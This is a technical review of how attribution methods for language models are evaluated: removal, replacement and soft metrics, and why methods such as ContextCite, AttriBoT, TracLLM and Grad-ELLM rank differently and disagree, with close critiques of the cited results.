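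The same setup shows how the removal operation can distort a method's results. Occlusion, the image version of leave-one-out, replaces pixels with a fixed colour. The true background was a very dark grey, with RGB values of 20, which a person would hardly distinguish from pure black. When Zhang and colleagues used that grey as the replacement, occlusion identified the relevant pixels much more precisely than it did with black, a common default. Integrated Gradients, which needs a reference image, failed their threshold with black and passed with the grey. If an occlusion method and a deletion metric both used black, they could share this error and therefore agree.

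Zhang and colleagues studied image models of an older design, not transformers or text. They also chose how strongly the network reacts to unfamiliar colours, so the experiment shows that artefacts can spoil a ranking of methods, but not how often they do so in trained language models. The correlations come from a fairly small set of methods and are probably imprecise.

### Replacing words instead of removing them

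Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried to avoid the artefact in language models by replacing important words with others that keep the text fluent. In their protocol, the attribution methods explain the decisions of one model, the predictor, and a second model, the editor, rewrites the input.

1. Train the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, each followed by its category and the original text, so that it learns to fill gaps in a way that suits a given category.
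2. Run the predictor on a new text, and note its answer and its second choice.
3. Have an attribution method rank the tokens by how much they favour the answer over the second choice.
4. Mask the top 10% of tokens, and ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the second choice.
5. If the predictor's answer doesn't change, mask another 10% and repeat, stopping at 50%.

On this view, the method that changes the answer with fewer masked tokens is more faithful. The predictors were the two versions of Gemma-2b described above, and the editors were three older open models, GPT-J-6B and two sizes of Pythia. Between 1% and 11% of the edited texts were out of distribution for the instruction-tuned predictor, far fewer than under deletion or masking. The next table averages the results over the three editors for 200 film-review sentences. Lower percentages are better.

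| Method | Fine-tuned predictor | Instruction-tuned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| Erasure | 35.2% | 41.1% |
| Gradient times input | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.0% | 43.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| Random order | 45.0% | 44.6% |

Erasure zeroes out one token at a time and records the effect, so it closely resembles leave-one-out. Its good result here is better evidence than a high top-1 drop, because the test does not repeat the operation that produced erasure's scores. Kernel SHAP also computes its scores from ablations, but on the fine-tuned predictor it did no better than a random order, possibly because it used too few samples. The protocol evidently doesn't favour ablation-based methods as a group.

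The differences are much smaller for the instruction-tuned predictor, where the best method beat a random order by only 3.5 percentage points. On a dataset of news topics, no method consistently beat a random order. The methods may be poor at explaining general-purpose models, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest. The test could also be too insensitive to distinguish the methods, since the editor often needed close to the maximum 50% whichever tokens it received.

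Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether the ranking of the methods depends on how the input is altered. For the fine-tuned predictor, the rankings were similar under the three editors, deletion, the two replacement tokens and attention masking. For the instruction-tuned predictor, only the rankings from the three editors agreed well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that the editors are more reliable. But all three editors had the same kind of training and filled gaps in the same way, so their rankings could also agree because the editors share errors.

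An editor that turns "superb" into "dreadful" probably introduces such an error, because it removes evidence for one answer and adds evidence for another. The measured effect then includes the influence of the new word as well as the loss of the old one. In the museum example, replacing 1987 with 1990 in sentence A would make it contradict sentence B. This artefact differs from the one that deletion causes, and we don't know whether it is smaller. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may change the answer by exploiting the predictor's shortcuts. They tested only classification, so their experiment included no long contexts or free-form responses.

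Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) apply a similar idea to image classifiers in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They use an image generator to repaint the most important 10% to 50% of a picture to look like the classifier's second-choice class. SmoothGrad ranked first for every convolutional network they tested under older metrics, which delete, blur or average pixels, but GradCAM or FullGrad ranked first under repainting. The older metrics also often failed to separate real attribution methods from random ones.

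However, their metric brings back some circularity because it partly relies on the attribution method it is meant to judge. When repainting succeeds, the score also depends on whether that method highlights the expected areas of the new picture. The researchers also report that their ranking agrees better with human preferences, but that is evidence only of plausibility.

### Scoring every method under a new removal operation

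A practical check is to compute each method's scores as usual, then run the removal tests with an operation that none of the methods used. A comparison of ContextCite, AT2 and average attention couldn't use deletion or attention masking, but it could replace each source with a fluent sentence on the same subject that lacks the relevant fact. This operation doesn't resemble any of the competing methods, unlike those in Ju and colleagues' film-review experiment.

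If two operations remove the same information, their results differ by

Δ₁(S) − Δ₂(S) = A₁(S) − A₂(S)

The information cancels out, so the comparison measures how much the artefacts differ, but not the size of either. If replacement causes no artefact in the museum example, the leave-one-out scores computed by deletion still rank C first, but their top-1 drop is 0.1 instead of 1.0. The method that ranks A first still gets 0.2, so it wins.

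Such a reversal would show that the original result depended on the removal operation, but not which operation was at fault, because the replacement sentences might have added something misleading. Some decline is also likely for leave-one-out at k = 1 even when the artefacts are small. It picks the source with the largest measured fall, which tends to be one whose artefact happened to be large and positive, and a new operation usually won't give that source as large an artefact.

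Changes in the methods' relative scores are more informative. If a shared artefact explains the lead of ablation-based methods, their lead over attention and gradients, which never used the old operation, should shrink. It also helps to include a random ranking, as Cohen and colleagues do for images. If removing random sources causes nearly as large a drop as removing the top-ranked ones, we can learn little about the methods from the test.

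If the ranking stays the same under the new operation, the winner's lead probably doesn't come from a peculiarity of the old one. Both operations could still disturb the model in the same way, for instance by interrupting an argument. The check doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, because when the context contains ten copies of a fact, the model can still use the other nine whether the experimenter deletes, masks or rewrites one. It also doesn't help when the model could have given the response from knowledge in its weights, because that response changes little under any of these operations.

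## How the ranking of methods changes with the metric

If removal tests favour the methods that resemble them, changing the metric should change which method ranks first, and in a predictable direction. Trinh and colleagues provide the most direct check for context attribution. They scored four methods by top-k drop and LDS, then by new metrics based on whether the model answers correctly. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine how a metric can also distort a ranking by letting one method keep more of the text than another.

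### Four methods under the removal metrics

Two of the four methods are ContextCite and AttriBoT, the system that Liu and colleagues built to approximate leave-one-out. The third, TracLLM, repeatedly splits the context in half, keeps the highest-scoring pieces at each stage, and stops when the pieces are single sources. It gives a piece S the larger of two numbers:

TracLLM(S) = max( 2 · [log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without S, Q)], log p(R | S, Q) − log p(R | Q) )

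The first number is twice the leave-one-out score, and the second is how much S raises the log-probability when it is the only context. If we ignore the splitting, the scores in the museum example are 4.8 for A, 4.7 for B and 2.0 for C, so TracLLM credits both sentences that state the year.

TokenShapley, the fourth method, scores sources without deleting anything. For each response token, it takes the vector from the model's last layer and looks for context tokens with similar vectors. It then divides the credit among them using a version of the Shapley value designed for nearest-neighbour methods. A source's score is the sum of its tokens' positive scores.

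Trinh and colleagues ran all four on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B on TyDi QA, the questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Top-1 drop | Top-3 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.23 | 113.75 | 126.62 | 0.97 |
| AttriBoT | 38.94 | 48.50 | 51.57 | 0.88 |
| TracLLM | 17.26 | 40.08 | 51.80 | 0.64 |
| TokenShapley | 11.24 | 35.21 | 47.29 | 0.39 |

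Five datasets and three models give 15 comparisons of the methods. ContextCite has the highest LDS in all 15. AttriBoT has the largest top-1 drop in 12. For the top-3 drop, AttriBoT leads in only four and ContextCite leads in the other 11. This is roughly what would be expected from the procedures that the methods share with the metrics, since leave-one-out's guarantee covers only k = 1.

The results are less informative about methods that don't work by removal, since Trinh and colleagues included no attention or gradient method. TokenShapley is the only one of the four that leaves the context intact, although their discussion lists it with the removal-based methods. It has the lowest LDS in all 15 comparisons. The removal metrics may be unfair to it, or it may be a poor method. On HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, its top-1 drop is 0.88, compared with 22 to 42 for the other three, which suggests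 it usually misses the sources that matter there. The tables include no random ranking to compare it with.

### A lead that exact leave-one-out would not allow

With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite has a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT on TyDi QA (64.23 against 38.94), HotpotQA (41.66 against 23.29) and, very slightly, CNN DailyMail (52.79 against 52.48). Exact leave-one-out can't score lower than another method at k = 1 when the method and the test match, so this comparison must not fully meet those conditions.

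Approximation is one possible explanation. Trinh and colleagues give the exact leave-one-out formula for AttriBoT's score but don't specify which of its shortcuts they used. Reusing stored computation is the only one that leaves the scores unchanged. Using a smaller stand-in model, or making a first pass over whole paragraphs, can miss the most important sentence.

AttriBoT's top five sources together cause a drop of 51.57, less than ContextCite's top source causes alone. For approximation error to explain a gap this large, AttriBoT would often have to leave that source out of its top five. But Liu and colleagues found that a small model could discard half the sources and still keep 90% of the important ones.

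A difference in set-up seems more likely, because ContextCite's figures hardly change from one model to the other, while every other method's figures rise sharply. The next table shows top-1 drops on TyDi QA and on Natural Questions, a dataset of search-engine questions.

| Method | TyDi QA, Llama-3-8B | TyDi QA, Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
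| ContextCite | 64.23 | 61.66 | 34.07 | 92.12 |
| AttriBoT | 38.94 | 99.75 | 34.21 | 92.67 |
| TracLLM | 17.26 | 50.23 | 14.31 | 44.16 |
| TokenShapley | 11.24 | 49.81 | 12.39 | 48.35 |

On Natural Questions, the log-probability drops for all four methods are about three or four times as large with Qwen3-8B as with Llama-3-8B. On TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, ContextCite's drops are about the same with both models, while those of the other three methods increase much as they do on Natural Questions. This would happen if the ContextCite runs on these three datasets used different responses from the other runs, or divided the context into sources differently. A difference in response length could be enough, because a log-probability is a sum over tokens and can fall further for a longer response. The figures don't establish whether the runs differed, or how.

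The pattern is clearer without the six doubtful comparisons (two models on three datasets). In the remaining nine, AttriBoT always has the largest top-1 drop, and ContextCite has the largest top-3 drop in eight. But AttriBoT's lead over ContextCite at k = 1 is about 5% or less in eight of the nine. Which of these two methods ranks first depends on the metric, as Trinh and colleagues argue, but they are so close on most of these datasets that a user's choice between them hardly matters.

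### What the model already knows

Trinh and colleagues' larger criticism of removal metrics concerns knowledge already stored in the model's weights. They distinguish between a source contributing through its text and contributing through the knowledge it carries. A source that repeats what the model already knows, like the document about Germany's capital, can contribute in the second way and still get a low score.

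In a removal test, knowledge in the model's weights acts like an extra copy of the fact that the experimenter can't delete. Suppose the museum model had learned the opening year in training, and the log-probability of its response fell only from −1.0 with all three sentences to −1.3 with none. Removing all three would then cause a drop of only 0.3, so the top-k drop could hardly distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. The LDS doesn't account for the size of effects, so it would rank the eight versions of the context by differences of a few hundredths, many of which might reflect only wording.

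A source can score low for at least three reasons: it is irrelevant, another source repeats it, or the model's weights already encode the fact. Running the model once without any context helps identify the third. If the response stays about as probable, the weights are enough to produce it, but the run doesn't show whether the model used its weights or the context when it had both.

Trinh and colleagues studied this under controlled conditions by training knowledge into the models' weights. They used the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuned each model on one of its two text collections with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Accuracy without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

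The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 questions, each with a context of six passages. Three passages come from the collection used for fine-tuning, so they are labeled "in-weight". The other three come from a collection the model never saw during fine-tuning and are labeled "in-context". GPT-4o picked the most relevant passages from each collection and joined them into one document with short transitions.

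### Scoring by correct answers

The first new metric, the base-model context attribution score (BCS), uses the model before fine-tuning. It compares accuracy under four conditions: no context, the full context, the full context without a method's top k passages, and only those k passages.

Util = (Acc(top k only) − Acc(no context)) / (Acc(full) − Acc(no context))

RmI = (Acc(full) − Acc(top k removed)) / (Acc(full) − Acc(no context))

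BCS = √(Util · RmI)

Util (utility) is the share of the context's benefit that the top k passages provide on their own. RmI (removal impact) is the share that is lost when they are removed. Their geometric mean is high only if both are high. The table gives the BCS for k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.29 / 0.38 |
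| TokenShapley | 0.16 / 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.36 / 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 / 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.55 / 0.66 |

TracLLM ranks first in seven of the nine settings, though it came third on the LDS in most of the earlier comparisons. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that likelihood metrics don't measure everything that makes an attribution good.

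The paper's own argument about matching also applies to BCS, which again deletes passages and reruns the model. BCS combines the effect of removing the top passages with the effect of keeping only those passages. TracLLM's score combines the same two conditions, but it measures log-probability, while BCS measures correct answers. TracLLM ranks first under BCS, so the top method is again the one whose procedure most resembles the metric.

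This can't be the whole explanation, because TracLLM also does well on the removal half alone. At k = 1 its RmI on Llama-3-8B is 0.75, compared with 0.38 for AttriBoT, and it also leads AttriBoT on the other two models. If the match between method and metric were all that counted, a leave-one-out method like AttriBoT should score highest when one passage is removed. Evidently, the passage whose removal most lowers the probability of a response is not always the one whose removal makes the answer wrong.

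The two sets of results also come from different datasets. Trinh and colleagues report top-k drop and LDS on five question-answering and summarisation datasets, but BCS only on WMDP-Cyber++, where the sources are six long passages. TracLLM might also lead on WMDP-Cyber++ under top-k drop. Reporting all the metrics on the same questions would show whether it does.

Some of the BCS figures may also depend on very few questions. For Llama-3-8B, all 18 Util and RmI values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, after rounding, but TokenShapley's are not. This would happen if the full context had added only eight correct answers, or if it had added eight percentage points and accuracies were rounded to the nearest point. In the first case, one question would move a value by 0.125, more than the gap between the top two methods on that model at k = 2 and k = 3.

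BCS doesn't solve the problem of duplicates either. Suppose the museum model answers correctly whenever it has A or B. With k = 1, choosing A gives a Util of 1 but an RmI of 0, because B still supplies the year. The BCS is therefore 0, and it is also 0 for choosing B or C. With k = 2, choosing A and B gives a perfect BCS of 1.

### Whether scores should stay the same after fine-tuning

The second metric, cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC), compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, which averages the agreement between the tops of two lists:

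CAC = (1 − ρ) · Σ ρᵈ⁻¹ · (number of passages that both top-d lists contain) / d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

The main results use ρ = 0.5, which puts half the weight on the first passage, so two lists that differ only in the order of their first two passages score 0.5. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of the other two metrics, 2 · BCS · CAC / (BCS + CAC).

CAC ranges from 0.34 to 0.56 across all methods and models. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score between 0.31 and 0.33 on average, depending on how one treats the end of the list. AttriBoT and TracLLM both score 0.34 on Qwen3-8B, so each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning agree barely more than unrelated rankings would.

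Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure. In their view, a passage that contributes to the answer still contributes after the model has learned its content, so its score shouldn't change. That is true of corroborative attribution, but under the contributive definition the score should fall, because the answer depends less on the passage once the model has learned its content. The fine-tuning collection contains only three of the six passages, so even a perfect contributive method should give those three lower scores after fine-tuning, which can change the ranking. A method that scored passages by their similarity to the correct answer, without using the language model, would have a CAC of 1.

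The scores mostly change as the contributive definition predicts. After fine-tuning, the scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall, while those of TokenShapley, which don't use the response's probability, changed only slightly. Yet TokenShapley's CAC is also low, at 0.42 to 0.46. Some of the differences in passage rankings may therefore come from passages with nearly equal scores, or from changes in the model unrelated to the new knowledge. Fine-tuning a copy of each model on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change without the new knowledge.

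These doubts also apply to APS. On Qwen3-8B at k = 3, TracLLM has a higher BCS than TokenShapley (0.65 against 0.53) but a lower APS (0.45 against 0.47). TokenShapley's small advantage in CAC, in the range just above chance, reversed the order. Trinh and colleagues present APS as a complement to likelihood metrics rather than a universal measure, which seems right, but anyone who wants contributive scores has little reason to count CAC at all.

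### Telling the two kinds of knowledge apart

The last of the new metrics, source separation precision (SSP), is the share of passages that a method correctly labels "in-weight" or "in-context". None of the four methods outputs these labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to derive them from the scores. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as in-context if it receives at least an equal share (here, one sixth) of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the threshold depends on how well the model can recover the response without context. If the model can recover it fully, a passage needs at least half the top passage's score to count as in-context.

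TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B had the best SSP, 0.52, but guessing gives 0.5. On the two smaller models, the scores separated the two labels no better than chance at any threshold.

This is good evidence against reading a low attribution score as a sign that the model relied on its weights, but weaker evidence that the scores are wrong. SSP uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model does not. The fine-tuned model needs none of the six passages to answer these questions, so correct contributive scores would be near zero for every passage, whatever its label. A harder but fairer test would use questions that require one fact from the weights and another from the context.

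The labels also record where a passage came from, not what the model used. Trinh and colleagues write that the question and its correct answer both come from the training data. If fine-tuning included the answers, the model could have memorised them without learning much from the passages labelled in-weight.

### Methods that keep different amounts of text

The top-k drop at least removes the same number of sources for every method, which some other metrics don't do. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, objected that deleting the top tokens treats them all as equally important, and proposed "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency keeps each element of a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score, which is between 0 and 1, and sets the rest to zero. Soft comprehensiveness uses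 the same probability to remove elements.

The change affected the ranking of methods. Zhao and Aletras measured how often each metric rated a real method's scores above random ones. Under ordinary comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT, a gradient-related method, came fourth of five, with 37%. Under the soft version it came first, with 56%. The averages over all five methods were 39% and 53%, so even the better metric rated real scores above random ones only slightly more than half the time.

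Huang and Chan noticed that the soft metrics let each method set the amount of text it keeps. If the scores of m tokens are s₁ to sₘ, the expected share of tokens kept is their mean:

π̂ = (s₁ + … + sₘ) / m

A method with dense scores, where many tokens score fairly high, keeps more of the text than a method with sparse scores. The dense method may then look better on sufficiency just because the model has more text.

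The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and input so that the mean of the resulting scores equals a target π. The example below uses four tokens with invented scores and a target of 0.5.

| | Original scores | Expected tokens kept | α | Corrected scores | Expected tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse method | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.95, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 2.0 |
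| Dense method | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 0.86, 0.60, 0.37, 0.18 | 2.0 |

Huang and Chan then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the perturbation, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let H₀ be the distance when all embeddings are zero, H(keep) the distance when the text keeps tokens according to the corrected scores, and H(remove) the distance when it loses them. The metrics are

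π-Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H(keep)) / H₀

π-Soft-NC = H(remove) / H₀

The first measures sufficiency and the second measures comprehensiveness, and higher scores are better for both. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The correction keeps the ranking of the tokens but changes the proportions between their scores. In the table, the sparse method gives the minor tokens a ninth of the top token's score, and the corrected version gives them more than a third. A score of exactly zero stays zero under any positive power, so a method that scores 70% of tokens at zero can't reach a target of 0.5 unless the software adjusts the scores first.

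As Huang and Chan write it, the perturbation also either zeroes a token's whole embedding or leaves it intact, whereas Zhao and Aletras mask parts of the embedding. Each individual test input is therefore disrupted as much as it would be under ordinary deletion, so the artefacts that soft metrics were meant to reduce probably remain.

The top-k drop has a milder form of the same problem when sources differ in length. Removing three long sentences takes away more text than removing three short ones, and average attention tends to rank long sentences higher. Removing the same number of tokens for every method would correct for this.

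### Rankings before and after the correction

An earlier version of Huang and Chan's paper gives both sets of sufficiency scores for a Llama model on IMDb film reviews. The two sets use different scales, so only the order of methods within each set can be compared.

| Method | Words kept, original metric | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 |
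| Layer gradient × activation | 19 | 0.091 | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.401 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.384 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 |

Before the correction, the two methods that keep the most text rank highest and the one that keeps the least ranks last, as we would expect if the amount of text drove the scores. After it, attention rises from eighth to third, and layer gradient × activation falls from third to joint last.

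The top two methods don't change, and one of them assigns scores at random. Random scores also came second on π-Soft-NC for these reviews, and first on average with a Mistral model. A metric that ranks random scores above seven real methods may be measuring something other than attribution quality, even when the amount of text is held equal. The revised version reports that random scores do poorly. For Llama-3.1-70B, they come last on π-Soft-NS, averaging 0.51 against 0.59 to 0.62 for the other methods, though they still rank above three real methods on π-Soft-NC.

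### Whether the metric favours Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan introduced their metric in the same paper as Grad-ELLM, a gradient-based method that the metric ranks highly. For a token i and one layer of the model, Grad-ELLM computes

G(i) = max(0, Σ w_c · λᵢ · v_ic), summed over every channel c

Here v_ic is the c-th number in token i's value vector, and w_c is the gradient of the next token's raw score with respect to the c-th number in the attention output. λᵢ measures how well token i matches the attention query. Grad-ELLM rescales these matches to run from 0 to 1 instead of using the actual attention weights, which are usually concentrated on a few tokens. The rescaling makes the scores dense, and Grad-ELLM then sums G(i) over several layers.

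None of Grad-ELLM's steps removes a token, so it doesn't share a procedure with the metric. Value Zeroing is closer to the metric, since it zeroes token representations one at a time and measures the effect. In a variant of the test that holds the attention weights at their original values, Value Zeroing ranks first of nine methods on average π-Soft-NC for Llama-3.1-8B, and Grad-ELLM ranks seventh.

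The tuning of Grad-ELLM is a more serious concern. In the revised version, Huang and Chan choose its number of layers from five options, separately for each dataset and model, based on the same metrics they use to compare methods. Their attention baseline uses only the last layer. Picking the best of five results raises a method's score even if the differences between the options are noise. Choosing the number of layers on separate examples, and giving the attention baseline the same choice, would remove this advantage.

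The choice of metric could easily affect which method ranks first. On Llama-3.1-70B, Grad-ELLM's average π-Soft-NC is 0.420 and attention's is 0.416. On π-Soft-NS, Grad-ELLM ranks fifth of eight, and the revised paper claims no overall winner on that metric.

Averaging over datasets can also mislead, because π-Soft-NC scores can exceed 1. In the earlier version's Llama results, Grad-ELLM scored 2.46 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and 0.30 on SST2, another set of film reviews, so BoolQ contributed about eight times as much as SST2 to its average. Grad-ELLM had the best average over the five datasets, but Value Zeroing would have ranked first without BoolQ.

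Huang and Chan also score the methods on the older Deletion and Insertion metrics, which they did not design, by counting how often the prediction changes. With Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-ELLM ranks third of nine on Deletion and seventh on Insertion. Using the actual attention weights makes its scores sparser and improves its average on both metrics. Huang and Chan attribute the weaker results to dense scores, in which a little noise can swap the order of two tokens. The rescaling that makes the scores dense therefore makes Grad-ELLM less accurate on metrics that use only the order of the tokens.

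## Why methods disagree about the same response

Two methods can rank different sources first even when they explain the same response from the same model. One may be wrong, but they may also estimate different quantities, or one may have used too few ablations. Two methods that agree may both be wrong, because methods with the same target can share errors.

### Measuring disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on one prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so they mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs.

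The simplest measure based on these habits is the overlap of the top k, the share of one method's k highest-scoring sources that are also in the other's top k:

Overlap(a, b, k) = |Topₖ(a) ∩ Topₖ(b)| / k

Rank correlation uses the whole order. One version is Spearman's coefficient, which the LDS also uses. Another is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of sources:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

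In the museum example, leave-one-out orders the sentences C, A, B and the linear fit orders them A, B, C. Both put A above B, but they order the other two pairs differently.

| Measure | Leave-one-out against linear fit | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's τ | −0.33 | 0.0 |
| Spearman's coefficient | −0.5 | 0.0 |

An overlap of 0.5 is the lowest possible value here, because any two pairs chosen from three sentences share at least one sentence. The linear fit ranks the sentences in the same order as the invented attention scores, which involve no ablations, but in a different order from leave-one-out, which uses the same measurements as the fit.

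Rank correlation can mislead in long contexts because it counts every pair of sources equally. In one example from the ContextCite paper, two of 98 sentences account for most of the response. Suppose two methods rank these two sentences first, in the same order, and order the other 96 at random. Their top-2 overlap is 1, but their average τ is 0.04, because 4,560 of the 4,753 pairs consist of two randomly ordered sentences. ContextCite gives most sources a score of exactly zero, which leaves their order arbitrary.

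### A question about field goals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues show three methods side by side on a report of an American football game. Asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini responds that it was 21 yards, then adds that he made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The methods attribute this second statement to individual tokens of the report.

AT2 and a surrogate model fitted to 256 ablations both give high scores to similar tokens, which are related to the statement. Average attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

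Two of the three methods agree, but they aren't independent, because both learn to predict the effects of ablation. The surrogate learns from ablations of this match report, and AT2 learned from ablations of other texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the surrogate, given enough ablations, as "an oracle of sorts" for AT2. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that AT2 can predict the effects of ablations without running them on this text, but it adds little evidence that the model relied on those tokens in any other sense.

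AT2 and average attention differ only in how much weight they give each attention head, so their disagreement comes from the weights AT2 learned from ablations. Average attention's poor results in removal tests on this model are better evidence against it than the impression that its top token is arbitrary, which is a judgement of plausibility.

The same pattern appears in a randomly chosen summary of an article about Hillary Clinton, with sentences as sources. For each method, Cohen-Wang and colleagues show every sentence that scores above a fifth of that method's maximum. AT2 and the surrogate each have five such sentences and share three of them. Average attention has three such sentences and shares only one with each of the other two methods.

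Methods with the same target can still disagree. In a HotpotQA example about two magazines, AT2 marks one short span, while the surrogate marks more than twenty fragments across the context. The sources in this example are tokens, and the context probably has far more than 256 of them, so many of the surrogate's scores could be noise. Running more ablations would show whether the extra fragments persist.

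### Earlier results on classifiers

After Jain and Wallace's 2019 study of attention, several researchers took a higher correlation with established methods as a sign that a new version of attention was more faithful. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* by comparing attention with five attribution methods on film reviews and pairs of sentences. They used DistilBERT, a small transformer, and an older recurrent network. The table gives the average τ between some of the methods on DistilBERT for four of the five datasets.

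| Pair of methods | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The methods that agree most are closely related, since Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Attention agrees with DeepLIFT more than LIME does on all four datasets, so if a low correlation with other methods counted against attention, it would also count against LIME. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods.

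Low correlations may look worse than they are. *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that a few strongly worded tokens usually indicate whether a review is positive, and that annotators may be unsure how to rank the rest. Several rankings could then be equally faithful, which is the same problem as with the 96 irrelevant sentences.

Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement among six methods. On criminal risk scores, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This split makes sense because the first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the distance from a reference input to estimate contributions.

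On a news topic classifier, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. That measure is very strict, since the lists ABCDE and FABCD share four of their five items but have none in the same position. The plain gradient and gradient times input had a top-11 overlap of 0.61 here, compared with about 0.25 expected by chance.

Krishna and colleagues then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. When they did choose, they often favoured the same few methods, which could reflect popularity more than accuracy.

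### Comparisons on generated text

Researchers have since applied these measures to models that write text. For example, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compares four methods pairwise on summarisation. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz instead use two metrics to score gradient, attention-gradient and perturbation methods separately on the same tasks and models.

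One of their tasks uses arithmetic word problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. Their coverage metric is the fraction of real sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total score. Their deletion metric replaces sentences in order of their scores and tracks how quickly the response becomes improbable. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

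| Method | Coverage (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.382 | 0.310 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.353 | 0.315 |
| Context length probing | 0.368 | 0.224 |
| ReAGent | 0.196 | 0.248 |
| Plain perturbation | 0.191 | 0.238 |

Integrated Gradients comes first on coverage and fourth on deletion. Plain perturbation, which replaces one sentence at a time and records the fall in log-probability, comes last on coverage and second on deletion. The methods must therefore have scored the sentences differently, but the table doesn't show that they picked out different sentences. A method that gives three real sentences shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets a coverage of zero, even though it gives the unrelated sentences nothing. Integrated Gradients may do well on coverage because it spreads its scores more evenly.

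The reversal also depends on the model. On Llama 3 8B, all three perturbation methods beat Integrated Gradients on both metrics, but on Llama 3 3B, Integrated Gradients beats plain perturbation on both.

Walker and Ewetz found that methods also disagree because they differ in how they treat text the model has already written. In the earlier response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", suppose the second sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from the first and 0.1 from a context sentence about his career, and the first gets all of its influence from a context sentence giving his birth year. A method that counts only direct influence ranks the career sentence first, with 0.1 against 0.0 for the birth-year sentence. Their attribution graph uses the same measurements but also multiplies influences along each path, so the birth-year sentence gets 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 and ranks first.

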